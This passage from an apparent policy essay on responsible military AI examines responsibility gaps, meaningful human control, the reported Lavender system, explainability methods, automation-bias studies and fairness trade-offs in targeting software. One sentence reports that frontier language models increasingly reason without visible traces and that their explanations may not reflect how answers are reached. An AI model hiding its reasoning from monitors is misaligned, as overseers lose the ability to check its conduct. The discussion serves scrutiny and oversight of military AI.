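Another reply uses consent to deny the first premise. On this view, people who design or use an unpredictable system can accept responsibility in advance for whatever it does, including things they could neither foresee nor control. Their acceptance must be informed and voluntary, so nobody can order them to give it. Voluntary acceptance is hard to ensure in an army, where a junior officer may have no safe way to decline. Some who defend this reply exclude weapons meant to kill, because they do not think consent can justify risking other people's lives.

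Responsibility can also be shared. *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide it, with developers answering for what follows from the design, and commanders and officials for what they allowed or failed to restrain. Schulzke rejects the inference that nobody is responsible because no single person had full control. The British requirement to name a person for each contributing factor follows the same idea. However, a large harm can result from many small faults, none serious enough to justify much blame. In the tanker case, a court might find that the labeller, the supplier and the tester each made a minor mistake, and the farmer's family would reasonably feel that this did not match the loss of a life.

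Sharing responsibility also depends on knowing who did what. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence institute for the study of Asia-Pacific security, argues that AI can help because software can record the information a commander considered and the options they rejected, whereas human decisions under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. This is a good point about what people saw and chose, but such records help less in explaining why a neural network marked a tanker as a fuel truck, because the log may contain only the label and a score.

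A critic could instead deny the sixth premise. Matthias himself observes that when nobody is at fault for an accident, society often accepts this and shares the cost. Himmelreich also doubts that responsibility gaps are wrong in themselves. Sparrow accepts that any war will involve accidents for which nobody can fairly be held responsible, but he objects to weapons that make such cases typical.

Himmelreich has the stronger argument about the weapons and targeting aids in use now, since somebody still decides whether to use them. But his reply works only if that person had a real choice and understood the risk. The ministry cannot ensure either by declaring that humans "must always be responsible". The duty holder's right to refuse could help with both, provided that refusing is a realistic option.

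### Tracking and tracing

Himmelreich defines control by what the commander's orders bring about. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven instead propose two conditions for control. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The *tracing* condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person who designed or used it, understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

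The strike on the water tanker fails both conditions, even though a person approved it. The commander had a strong reason to spare civilian vehicles, but the software could not respond to that reason because it had no separate category for civilian tankers. The strike fails the tracing condition because the supplier understood the weakness and the commander knew about the farmland, but nobody knew about both.

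On this account, a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles without live approval could be under human control, but only if it held fire when an airliner approached and an officer who understood the gun set its limits. Live human approval is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for control. This supports the British view that people can sometimes exercise control by setting limits in advance, although those limits might not meet the conditions for control.

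The tracking condition is harder to apply when people's reasons conflict. A general may want fast strikes while a legal adviser wants another check, and a system that responds to one will frustrate the other. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions are more useful for identifying a loss of control than for deciding whose reasons should prevail.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

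A system's ability to meet such conditions depends largely on which tasks its designers leave to people. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires an analysis of how each system divides functions between people and AI, in every mode and at every level of autonomy. To avoid an "accountability gap", the analysis must ensure that people remain both accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. A team therefore cannot meet the requirement just by naming an accountable person.

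For the tanker strike, the functions would include finding vehicles, classifying them, checking the classification against other intelligence, deciding to attack, firing and aborting. The designers assigned the first two to the software and the decision to the operator, but assigned the check to nobody. Listing the functions would have exposed the omission. The directive also recommends that where AI advises an operator, the team identify other sources of the same information to judge how much influence the AI has. If the software's label is the only evidence that a vehicle is a fuel truck, the label in effect determines the operator's decision.

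The training card on responsibility suggests procedures for switching a system on and off, conditions under which it may act alone, and a means to override it. It also recommends training a system to recognise when it should consult a person. Intervention works only if operators have both the authority and the ability to act quickly, according to *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*. A young operator with an override button may still lack that authority if superiors expect an explanation for every use.

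### Approval without control

A required approval step can achieve very little. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described an AI system called Lavender that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, reportedly as many as 37,000 at one stage. The officers alleged that the army relied on it heavily early in the war, although a check of a sample had found it wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was reportedly that the person was a man.

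The Israeli military denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently to verify that an attack would be lawful.

If about 10% of the people marked were not militants, the system's precision was about 90%. Across 37,000 people, that would mean about 3,700 wrongly marked. Confirming that the target was male could catch a wrongly marked woman, but not a wrongly marked man. More time would have solved this only if the officers also had other evidence to consult. If the allegations are accurate, these approvals gave people almost no control, because the fact that mattered most, whether the man was a militant, could hardly affect the decision. If the military's account is accurate, the analysts'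 separate examination could have been a real safeguard. Records of how long each review took and which sources the analyst opened would do much to settle the dispute, but the public has not seen any.

British policy would not clearly prevent the practice Abraham's sources described. The ministry requires people to remain in control, but JSP 936 sets no minimum time or standard of evidence for approving a target. Automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) and pressure to keep pace with the fighting weaken a short review further.

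When an empty approval leads to disaster, the person who gave it is the easiest to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may take the blame for a failure they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe it was closed. Investigators criticised the operators' mistakes, although the design of the control room had helped to cause them.

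Sparrow worries that nobody will be responsible for a machine's actions, whereas Elish worries that the wrong person will be. Elish's concern is more pressing for systems that keep a human in the process, and a rule that some human must always be responsible can make the problem worse by giving investigators a reason to stop at the first human they find. The ministry partly guards against this by recognising that operators are not solely responsible. Whether that protects operators after a wrong strike will depend on the evidence. In the tanker case, a log showing that the operator had 15 seconds, no second source and no warning about tankers would give an inquiry reason to examine the roles of the commander and the supplier. Without such a log, the clearest evidence would be the operator's approval.

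## Understanding by operators, commanders and the public

In the hypothetical strike on the water tanker, the operator had an image, a label and 15 seconds. Under the third principle, the project team should have worked out long before then what an operator must know to approve or refuse a strike responsibly. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends explanations suited to the needs of each group, such as designers, users, regulators, civilians and allied forces. It does not expect everyone to know everything about a system.

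### Who needs to know what

Software that identifies military vehicles in drone footage gives at least six groups something to decide.

| Person | What they decide | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Whether to approve this strike | That the label comes from AI, which vehicles the software confuses, how likely this label is to be wrong, and where to find other evidence |
| Commander | Where and when to use the software | The terrain and traffic in which testers tried it, its error rates there, and how long operators will have to check a label |
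| Risk owner | Whether to accept the remaining risk | How often the software fails, how much harm a failure could do, and how strong the evidence is |
| Tester | Whether the software meets its requirements | What the designers intended, what data they used and what they assumed |
| Ally | Whether to act on its labels in a joint operation | What each label covers, and how the ally's own sensors and rules differ from the British ones |
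| Member of the public | Whether to support its use | What it is for, who controls it, how often it has gone wrong and how to complain |

The tester needs far more technical detail than the operator, but shortening the tester's file is not enough to meet the operator's needs. The supplier's warning about tankers was in an appendix and never reached the person approving the strike. Such a warning is useful to an operator only if it appears on the screen beside the words "fuel truck".

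JSP 936 requires developers to supply every model intended for real use with the information people need to judge its risks, which should include its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses. Any document or image made with the help of AI must also be marked as such. Otherwise, if an analyst copies the software's label "fuel truck" into an intelligence report, a commander may assume that a person identified the vehicle.

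When secrecy, privacy or a supplier's intellectual property prevents full disclosure, the team should find another way to give people enough understanding. *What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development*, a card from the ministry's training set, suggests giving operators a summary of the risks, partly because full details could overwhelm them.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The ministry describes understanding as a combination of transparency and explainability. Dividing these further is useful because a person can have one kind of knowledge about a system and lack another.

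*Transparency* is openness about the system as a whole, including what it is for, who built it and what data they used. An *explanation of a single output* gives the reasons for one result, such as why the software classified a vehicle as a fuel truck. *Knowledge of limits* means knowing the conditions in which the system tends to fail. *Stated uncertainty* is a measure of how likely a particular output is to be wrong.

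An operator could see every number inside a neural network and still not know whether to trust its label. An operator who doesn't know how the network works, but knows that it mislabels tankers, would be better placed to refuse a strike based on that label. JSP 936 recommends that all models be transparent, explain their outputs where appropriate and provide measures of uncertainty that their various users can understand.

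Uncertainty is hard to state accurately. A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so that about 80 of every 100 labels marked "80% confident" are correct. Raw scores from neural networks are often not calibrated, and even a calibrated figure can become wrong when the software is used in a different place. About 95% of the flags from the recogniser described earlier were correct at the front, but only about 15% were correct on the road network. If the display still showed 95% on the road network, it would badly mislead operators there.

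### How explanation methods work

A saliency map shows which parts of an image most affected the software's answer. In one version, the program calculates how much the score for "fuel truck" would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, and highlights the pixels with the largest effect. In another, it covers one patch at a time. If covering the vehicle's cylindrical tank cuts the score from 0.92 to 0.30, the map shows that patch as important.

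If such a map highlights the road surface instead of the vehicle, the software has probably learned to recognise the wrong thing. The map would have been less useful in the tanker case, because water tankers and fuel trucks both have a large cylindrical tank. A map highlighting the tank would have looked sensible to the operator and might have increased their confidence in a wrong label.

Feature attribution divides the credit for a result among the facts that the software used. One common method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. Suppose a program scores vehicles from 0 to 100 as possible targets, using their shape and their distance from a known army depot. A certain vehicle scores 10 when the program has neither fact, 40 with its shape alone, 20 with its location alone and 90 with both. The Shapley value of a fact is the average amount it adds, taken over every order in which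 the program could receive the facts:

shape = ½[(40 − 10) + (90 − 20)] = 50

location = ½[(20 − 10) + (90 − 40)] = 30

The two values add up to 80, the difference between the lowest score and the final score. Engineers have to decide how to run the program without a given fact, for instance by substituting an average location, and a different choice can change the values.

The result gives an analyst reason to check whether the depot is still there, because the depot accounts for more than a third of the rise in the score. But the attribution describes how the program used its data, not whether the data were true. If the army abandoned the depot last year and nobody updated the record, the location would still receive its 30 points.

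A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, training data, test results and known weaknesses. The ministry has produced a template for its own staff. A commander can learn about a model's weaknesses from the card before the drone takes off, although the card cannot explain individual outputs. In the tanker strike, one accurate line about civilian tankers would have helped more than a saliency map, provided that the commander read it.

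### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A useful explanation helps people reject more of a system's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. Few studies have tested whether explanations do this for soldiers.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the largest recent experiments with military personnel. The researchers built a close copy of a real targeting aid and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants were reluctant to follow a machine's advice (algorithm aversion), especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Adding "explainable AI" features reduced this reluctance and led participants to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully.

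*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes what appears to be the same research, which Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but this difference disappeared when the information was more detailed.

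This is good evidence that the information on the screen changes decisions, but greater willingness to follow the software helps only when the software is right. If it has mistaken a water tanker for a fuel truck, the operator's reluctance protects the farmer, and an explanation that removes that reluctance could get him killed. The reported results do not establish whether participants became better at spotting wrong recommendations, or whether a saliency map would have the same effect as more detail about the target.

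There is also evidence that explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) draws on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to question the software and verify its answers independently. An operator may therefore benefit more from a second photograph taken from another angle than from a coloured map of the first one.

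Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, but those explanations may not show how a model reached its answer. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Testing instead of explanation

The ministry does not require a good explanation of each output before a system can be used. It accepts in JSP 936 that designers and operators may know how a learned system works in general but be unable to explain one of its decisions in terms a person can follow. The ministry cares about how well the system performs. Testing can establish the overall level of risk, and people can then judge whether the system is effective and safe enough to use.

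The argument has considerable merit. Soldiers already rely on search dogs without knowing how a dog recognises explosives. They trust the dog because trials have shown how often it is right, and because its handler knows what makes it less reliable. A well-tested system that gives no explanations can also be safer than a poorly tested one that gives plausible reasons for its mistakes.

However, an operator can learn little about a particular case from an overall error rate. Suppose testers examine 1,000 vehicles that the software has flagged and find 50 mistakes, an error rate of 5%. If 80 of the vehicles were near farms and 40 of those were flagged by mistake, half the flags near farms are wrong, compared with about 1% of flags elsewhere. An operator who relied on the 5% figure would greatly underestimate the chance that a flag on a vehicle in a farmyard is wrong.

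Testers can partly solve this by reporting results separately for each kind of place, but only for differences they thought to record, and every real case has details that no trial included. For example, the operator may see a man filling a cattle trough from the vehicle's hose, which makes it very likely that the vehicle carries water, whatever the software's error rate.

The law of war also requires judgements about particular attacks. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* examines how well the law's standards fit AI models whose workings even their designers do not understand. A commander may reasonably treat the software's test results as evidence about a target, as they would an informant's track record. An attack on a particular vehicle would be much harder to defend if the only evidence were that the software is usually correct.

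JSP 936 partly fills this gap. It recommends that a subject expert carry out additional checks on the output when AI supports important or risky decisions. This is a better safeguard than an explanation, because an expert with separate evidence can discover that the software's data are wrong. The checks are only recommended, but the ministry ought to make them compulsory for strikes on people wherever there is time. When there is no time, as when a ship is under missile attack, the main safeguard has to be the limits that people set in advance.

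Testing also leaves questions unanswered after a mistake. If a system mistakenly killed a farmer, telling his family that the software had met its performance target would do little to explain why he died. The 2022 policy requires the ministry to be able to audit either a system or its outputs "to a level that satisfies" the people formally responsible for it, so the standard can vary with how easily those people are satisfied.

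Evidence such as validation and calibration can justify trust in software that describes the present, but it is least helpful for software that proposes plans, because the output concerns the future. Testers can check thousands of vehicle labels against the correct answers, but they cannot rerun a campaign to find out whether a rejected plan would have been better. The US Army War College's *From Reliability to Fit* makes a similar point about language models in intelligence and planning.

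An essay in War on the Rocks compares the problem of judging an AI's plan with General Sherman's doubts about Ulysses Grant's plan to take Vicksburg in the American Civil War. Grant's plan looked unsound by conventional standards, but it worked. According to the essay, advanced AI will probably suggest strategies that seem just as strange. But a bad plan can look strange too, and Sherman at least knew Grant's record and could question him. A commander who cannot follow the reasoning behind a machine's plan should ask staff to check its assumptions one by one, such as how much fuel it requires and what happens if a bridge is down.

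### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Users need calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as its performance in the present conditions justifies. They can err by trusting it too much, known as automation bias, or too little, known as algorithm aversion. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias weakens a user's ability to control an AI system.

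During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its equipment for telling friend from foe. They describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid, and add that established practice favoured the automatic settings. The crews' trust therefore came partly from how the organisation had taught them to work.

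The opposite mistake occurred in 1988, when the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. A rule of always doubting the machine would not have saved the passengers.

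Horowitz and Kahn tested what influences this kind of reliance. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom, and they published the final version in 2024. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each.

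In most cases, participants gave an answer and then received advice. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was right, and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested. Participants could then change their answer.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after about 20% of the AI's suggestions, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle group as overconfidence, since people who know a little about AI may not know enough to recognise its limits. But these figures do not separate mistaken changes from corrections of wrong answers, which a decision aid is meant to produce.

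Kahn and colleagues' later study measured mistakes more directly. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers counted only the easier rounds, in which participants had enough information to check the AI's advice themselves.

| Result | West Point cadets | Similar members of the public |
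|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all AI-advice trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when its advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all AI-advice trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets made fewer mistakes of the kind that killed the Tornado's crew. They also changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). They were no better at taking correct advice, although that measure cannot distinguish distrust of the AI from confidence in their own answers.

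The study cannot prove that military education explains the cadets' results, because the cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the public, and took the survey three years later. They also did not have to make decisions under fire. Every participant answered before receiving advice, so the experiment may understate the problem with a real display that shows the label first.

The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. If the vehicle recogniser misses a tank, for example, the operator may never look at that part of the image. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* raises this danger for military leaders.

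Experts disagree about whether trusting AI too much or too little is the greater danger. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* puts automation bias first among the risks of human-machine teams. Shereshevsky objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume this bias without evidence. He and his colleagues found none in their experiment, though he stresses the limits of a single study. Both tendencies are real, and which one dominates seems to depend on the task, the stakes and the user. The ministry therefore cannot rely on a general theory of how soldiers treat AI and has to test the people who will use each system, including on cases where the system gives a wrong answer.

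High accuracy can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen 500 correct labels in a row has had no practice at catching a wrong one. So the good test results the ministry relies on may encourage people to stop checking.

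### Training for users

JSP 936 describes training as critical for both the people who operate a system and those who decide when to use it. Training has to cover unusual cases that strain the team and force it to fall back on other ways of working. Teams planning training should consider how users will learn to adjust their trust to different conditions.

When the ministry published the directive in November 2024, it had not yet set competency profiles for any AI-specific role, although it required training and supervision for all staff until they were competent. It offered some basic AI training and advised staff to combine this with training for their particular role. Horowitz and Kahn's results support that advice. If people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it most, a short introductory course on its own could make users more confident without improving their judgement. However,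 their survey did not test any course, so this is only a reason for caution.

Another card in the training set, *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, discusses a 2018 paper by Heather Roff and David Danks. They distinguish trust based on predictable behaviour from the trust people place in someone whose values and dispositions they understand. Predictability may be enough for a simple tool, but Roff and Danks argue that systems that adapt to a changing battlefield require the second kind of trust, which normal military training does little to develop. Talk of a machine's values is misleading if it suggests that soldiers should treat software as a comrade, but users do need enough experience with an adaptive system to know how it tends to respond when conditions change.

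For the vehicle recogniser, a good exercise would have trainees identify each vehicle before they see the software's label. Instructors would include some wrong labels and show the correct answers afterwards. They would need to record both how many wrong labels the trainees accepted and how many right ones they rejected. If a course reduced the wrong labels accepted from 20 in 100 to 5 but increased the right labels rejected from 10 in 100 to 40, it would have made trainees more suspicious of the software without making them better at judging when to trust it. Instructors would also need to repeat the exercise after a major software update, because the trainees' sense of when to trust the old version might no longer apply.

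### What allies and the public can know

The 2022 policy extends the principle to suppliers, allied forces and civilians. Allies need a shared vocabulary as much as they need access to the technology. If British software labels every vehicle with a large tank a "fuel truck", and an allied headquarters takes the label to mean a confirmed army vehicle, a label that is correct by British standards could lead to an unlawful strike. When the UK uses AI from abroad, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, which will be difficult if the ally will not reveal how it tested the system.

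*What does Understanding mean in the context of AI development* quotes the policy, which states that complete transparency is neither desirable nor practicable. But the policy also states that public consent depends on a shared understanding of what the systems do, how the ministry intends to use them and how it tries to ensure good results. The ministry promises to be as open about these matters as national security allows.

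The card recommends that public communication emphasise the purposes and benefits of AI, the safeguards and the procedures for dealing with risks. To judge whether the safeguards work, people would also need some account of failures. The ministry could publish how many serious errors each broad class of system had made, what harm resulted and what the ministry had changed in response, while withholding details that would help an enemy deceive the software.

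## Bias and harm mitigation

A count of serious errors is more useful if it shows who was harmed, since most of the errors may affect one village or one ethnic group. Under the fourth principle, the people responsible for a system must look for such patterns before they cause harm. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse the data, learning algorithms and models for unwanted bias. Where harm is possible, teams must also develop ways to monitor and reduce it.

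The directive lists physical harm, psychological harm and discrimination based on protected characteristics (such as race, sex or disability), but the list is not exhaustive. It omits privacy, which the directive covers elsewhere as a legal matter. A program that stores the faces and phone records of everyone in a town intrudes on their privacy even if it treats them all alike. A team that tested only for discrimination would miss that harm, as well as the fear caused by constant surveillance.

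### Three meanings of "bias"

Statistical bias is error that tends in one direction, as when a program that counts the people in a building usually counts too few. Unfair discrimination means treating a group worse without good reason. In deliberate weighting, a designer makes a system favour some results, for example by having it classify a vehicle as civilian whenever its status is in doubt.

Statistical bias and discrimination can each occur without the other. A rangefinder that always reads two metres short has a statistical bias but does not discriminate against anyone. Promotion software could predict perfectly which captains earlier boards would have chosen and still discriminate, if those boards had undervalued women.

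*Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2025), a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses "bias" only for leanings that are unintended, systemic and unfair. Its example is a targeting aid that recognises light-skinned civilians more often than dark-skinned ones because its training data were incomplete. A weapon programmed to attack one type of enemy tank is not biased in this sense, because its leaning is intended and justified.

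The British directive also allows deliberate biases, but the team must still consider the resulting harms and mitigate them "as appropriate". This is sensible because a bias introduced for a good reason can still have harmful side effects. For example, classifying vehicles as civilian when in doubt protects drivers, but it could also let a car bomb reach a checkpoint.

### How bias enters a system

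Bias can begin with the data an army collects, as two examples from SIPRI show. If the training images include nobody in a wheelchair, software that counts civilians near a target may fail to detect wheelchair users. If the software counts people by their phone signals, a poor village with few phones will look almost empty.

Labels can add bias even when the collection of images is complete. Suppose labellers mark every group of young men with rifles as fighters. The software may then misclassify hunters, or wedding guests who fire into the air to celebrate. More images would not help if the labellers kept following the same rule.

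Software cannot observe hostility directly, so engineers choose a measurable proxy for it. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, produced with the AI Now Institute, illustrates this with a fictional strike. A system gives a man called Christo a risk score of seven out of ten, based on his social media posts, his contacts and his journeys near an enemy base. It classes everyone who scores seven or more as a member of the opposing army. A baker who delivered to the base might have similar contacts and make similar journeys.

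Later in the story, software identifies four people loading trucks as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. The story cannot show how often such errors happen, but the assumption behind this one predates AI. An earlier background paper, SIPRI (2024), cites research on drone warfare and counterinsurgency that examines the practice of treating men of a certain age in a certain place as lawful targets.

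A proxy that works in one country can fail in another. Prepaid phone cards might help identify fighters in one region and be what most civilians use in another. At a SIPRI workshop in February 2025, experts considered a loitering munition, a weapon that circles an area until it finds a target. Its designers had trained it to hold fire when it detected arms raised above a head. Several participants objected that people signal surrender differently in different cultures.

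According to SIPRI, people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime and up to 30% during conflict. Software that relies on pre-war data may therefore be wrong about who is present and how quickly they can leave.

A system can become biased by learning from the results of its own advice. Suppose 2% of houses in each of two districts contain hidden weapons. Patrols search 900 houses in the first district and find weapons in 18, then search 100 in the second and find weapons in 2. Software that learns from the number of finds will rate the first district nine times as dangerous and recommend even more patrols there. Comparing finds per search would correct this if the patrols chose houses the same way in both districts.

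Relief work carries a similar risk. *Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) describes how the British Army used data to direct mass COVID testing in Liverpool in 2020. In an operation like that, counting cases instead of the share of positive tests would make the most heavily tested neighbourhoods look the most infected.

### When bias leads to unlawful harm

In targeting, bias can lead an army to mistake civilians for fighters, which breaches the principle of distinction, or to overlook civilians when it judges proportionality. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, connect bias to both of these principles of the law of war, but emphasise a third duty most, to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians. As SIPRI explains, an army can breach this duty through negligence alone. If it could have foreseen that its data left out a local minority,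 failing to notice would be a weak defence. By the same reasoning, a commander who acts on a flawed recommendation without further checks may be at fault even if the software's designers are too.

The law also prohibits "adverse distinction", or discrimination on grounds such as race, sex or religion. This rule clearly protects prisoners, but states and lawyers have not settled whether it applies to the choice of targets. SIPRI recommends that states clarify their views. Until Britain does so, project teams cannot know whether a targeting aid that overlooks one minority breaks this rule or only the general duties of care.

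### Better data and its price

JSP 936 describes correct data as having four properties. For a program that recognises military vehicles, they would mean the following.

- Relevant: the data suit the task and the conditions of use. Footage of motorways is a poor guide to farm tracks.
- Complete: the data cover the range of things the program may meet, in view of how common they are in the world. They include buses, ambulances and water tankers as well as tanks.
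- Balanced: the model sees enough of each class to learn it, even if the class is rare.
- Accurate: the labels are right, and the images come from the same kind of camera as the one on the drone.

Completeness and balance can conflict, since one follows real proportions and the other may require engineers to depart from them. Over-representing a rare class also inflates the model's scores for it. Let *b* be the base rate in the field and *t* the share of the class in the training data. If the scores were calibrated on the training mix, engineers can correct them as follows:

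odds in the field = odds in training × [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] ÷ [*t* ÷ (1 − *t*)]

Suppose half the vehicles in a classifier's training data are military, but only 1% of those on the road are. A score of 90% for "military" means odds of 9 to 1 in the training mix. On the road, the odds are 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. The correction is simple when the base rate is known, but in war people often have to guess it.

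Over-representation also adds no new information. Copying 20 pictures of wheelchair users 50 times produces 1,000 pictures of the same 20 people. Synthetic images add variety, but the UK Ministry of Defence warns that a model may respond to features in them that a person would not notice.

Testing will not reveal a gap in the training data if the test data have the same gap. JSP 936 recommends that when a team splits one data set into training, test and verification parts, each part have the same characteristics as the whole. If the full data set contains no wheelchair users, none of the parts will include them either. The directive therefore also recommends collecting verification data separately where possible.

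Deleting sensitive information is another incomplete remedy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a rule can be biased between groups even when it does not use group membership. If an army removed religion from its files but kept dialect, home district and weekly visits to a place of worship, software could still infer a person's religion from those details.

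To collect representative data on how a minority dresses, travels and gathers, an army may have to watch that minority more closely. Some of the experts SIPRI consulted called surveillance the downside of data that fit the local context. But people who keep their privacy may face a higher risk that software will misjudge them.

Limits on use can reduce both harms. Most of SIPRI's experts thought that armed forces should keep AI-enabled autonomous weapons out of populated areas and use them only against targets that are military by nature, such as weapons stores. That would rule out targeting people, or civilian buildings used as temporary command posts, because identifying such targets depends on interpreting behaviour. For weapons, such limits are a stronger safeguard than better data because they work even if nobody has noticed the gap in the data set.

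### Measuring errors for each group

An army that does use such software among civilians needs separate error rates for each group of people as well as for each kind of place. These rates are hard to measure for small groups. Suppose testers show the software 40 images of wheelchair users and it detects all of them. Its true miss rate could still be about 7%, since a system with that rate would detect all 40 about one time in 20 (0.928⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers who also want separate results for women, children and night-time images will soon run out of examples.

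In war, testers may not know the right answers either. A strike may leave only rubble to examine, and usually nobody investigates the people the software did not flag. Suppose an army follows up 200 flagged people in each of two districts.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fighters | 120 | 150 |
| Confirmed civilians | 30 | 20 |
| Unknown | 50 | 30 |
| Possible precision | 60% to 85% | 75% to 90% |

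The lower figure is the precision if every unknown person was a civilian, and the higher figure is the precision if they were all fighters. Because the ranges overlap, the army cannot tell in which district the software is more precise. If it left out the unknown cases, it would report 80% and 88%, which would look far more certain than they are.

Investigators can also share the software's bias. If they record every dead man of fighting age as a fighter, software that classifies such men the same way will seem almost faultless. An independent team should therefore examine a random sample of cases, including some the software cleared, using sources the software did not use. In exercises with actors, the correct answers are known in advance, but the actors may not behave as frightened villagers would.

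JSP 936 requires the ministry to monitor both a system's performance and its surroundings while it is in use. Changes in road traffic are easier to detect this way than a wrong judgement about a man who has been killed. If the error rate could be higher than the army can accept, the army should restrict what a flag can trigger. For example, a flag of uncertain quality may justify a second look by a drone but not a strike.

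### When measures of fairness conflict

Even with perfect records, a choice between different kinds of fairness would remain. This problem became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, software that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups.

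Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings are compatible. In the data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, and this difference forces the error rates apart when precision is equal. With *b* for the base rate, *q* for precision, *m* for the false-negative rate and *f* for the false-positive rate:

*f* = [*b* ÷ (1 − *b*)] × [(1 − *q*) ÷ *q*] × (1 − *m*)

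If two groups have the same precision and the same false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose software looks for fighters in two districts of 10,000 people each. Fighters make up 10% of the first district and 2% of the second. In both, the software has a precision of 80% and misses 10% of fighters.

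First district: *f* = (0.10 ÷ 0.90) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × 0.90 = 2.5%

Second district: *f* = (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (0.20 ÷ 0.80) × 0.90 ≈ 0.46%

The software wrongly flags 225 of the 9,000 civilians in the first district and 45 of the 9,800 in the second. A flag is equally reliable in both places, so an operator would see no difference. But a civilian in the first district is more than five times as likely to be flagged by mistake, only because more fighters live nearby.

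The army could make the false-positive rates equal, but only by giving up another kind of equality.

| What is equal in both districts | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (80%) and missed fighters (10%) | 2.5% of civilians wrongly flagged | 0.46% of civilians wrongly flagged |
| Missed fighters (10%) and civilians wrongly flagged (2.5%) | Precision 80% | Precision 42% |
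| Precision (80%) and civilians wrongly flagged (0.46%) | 83% of fighters missed | 10% of fighters missed |

In the middle row, the districts are equal because the second is made worse off, which helps nobody. To get the result in the last row, the army could randomly ignore about four in five flags in the first district, which would protect civilians but make the software nearly useless.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a simple flag. They considered three conditions: scores should be calibrated within each group, people with the property in question should receive the same average score in both groups, and people without it should also receive the same average score in both groups.

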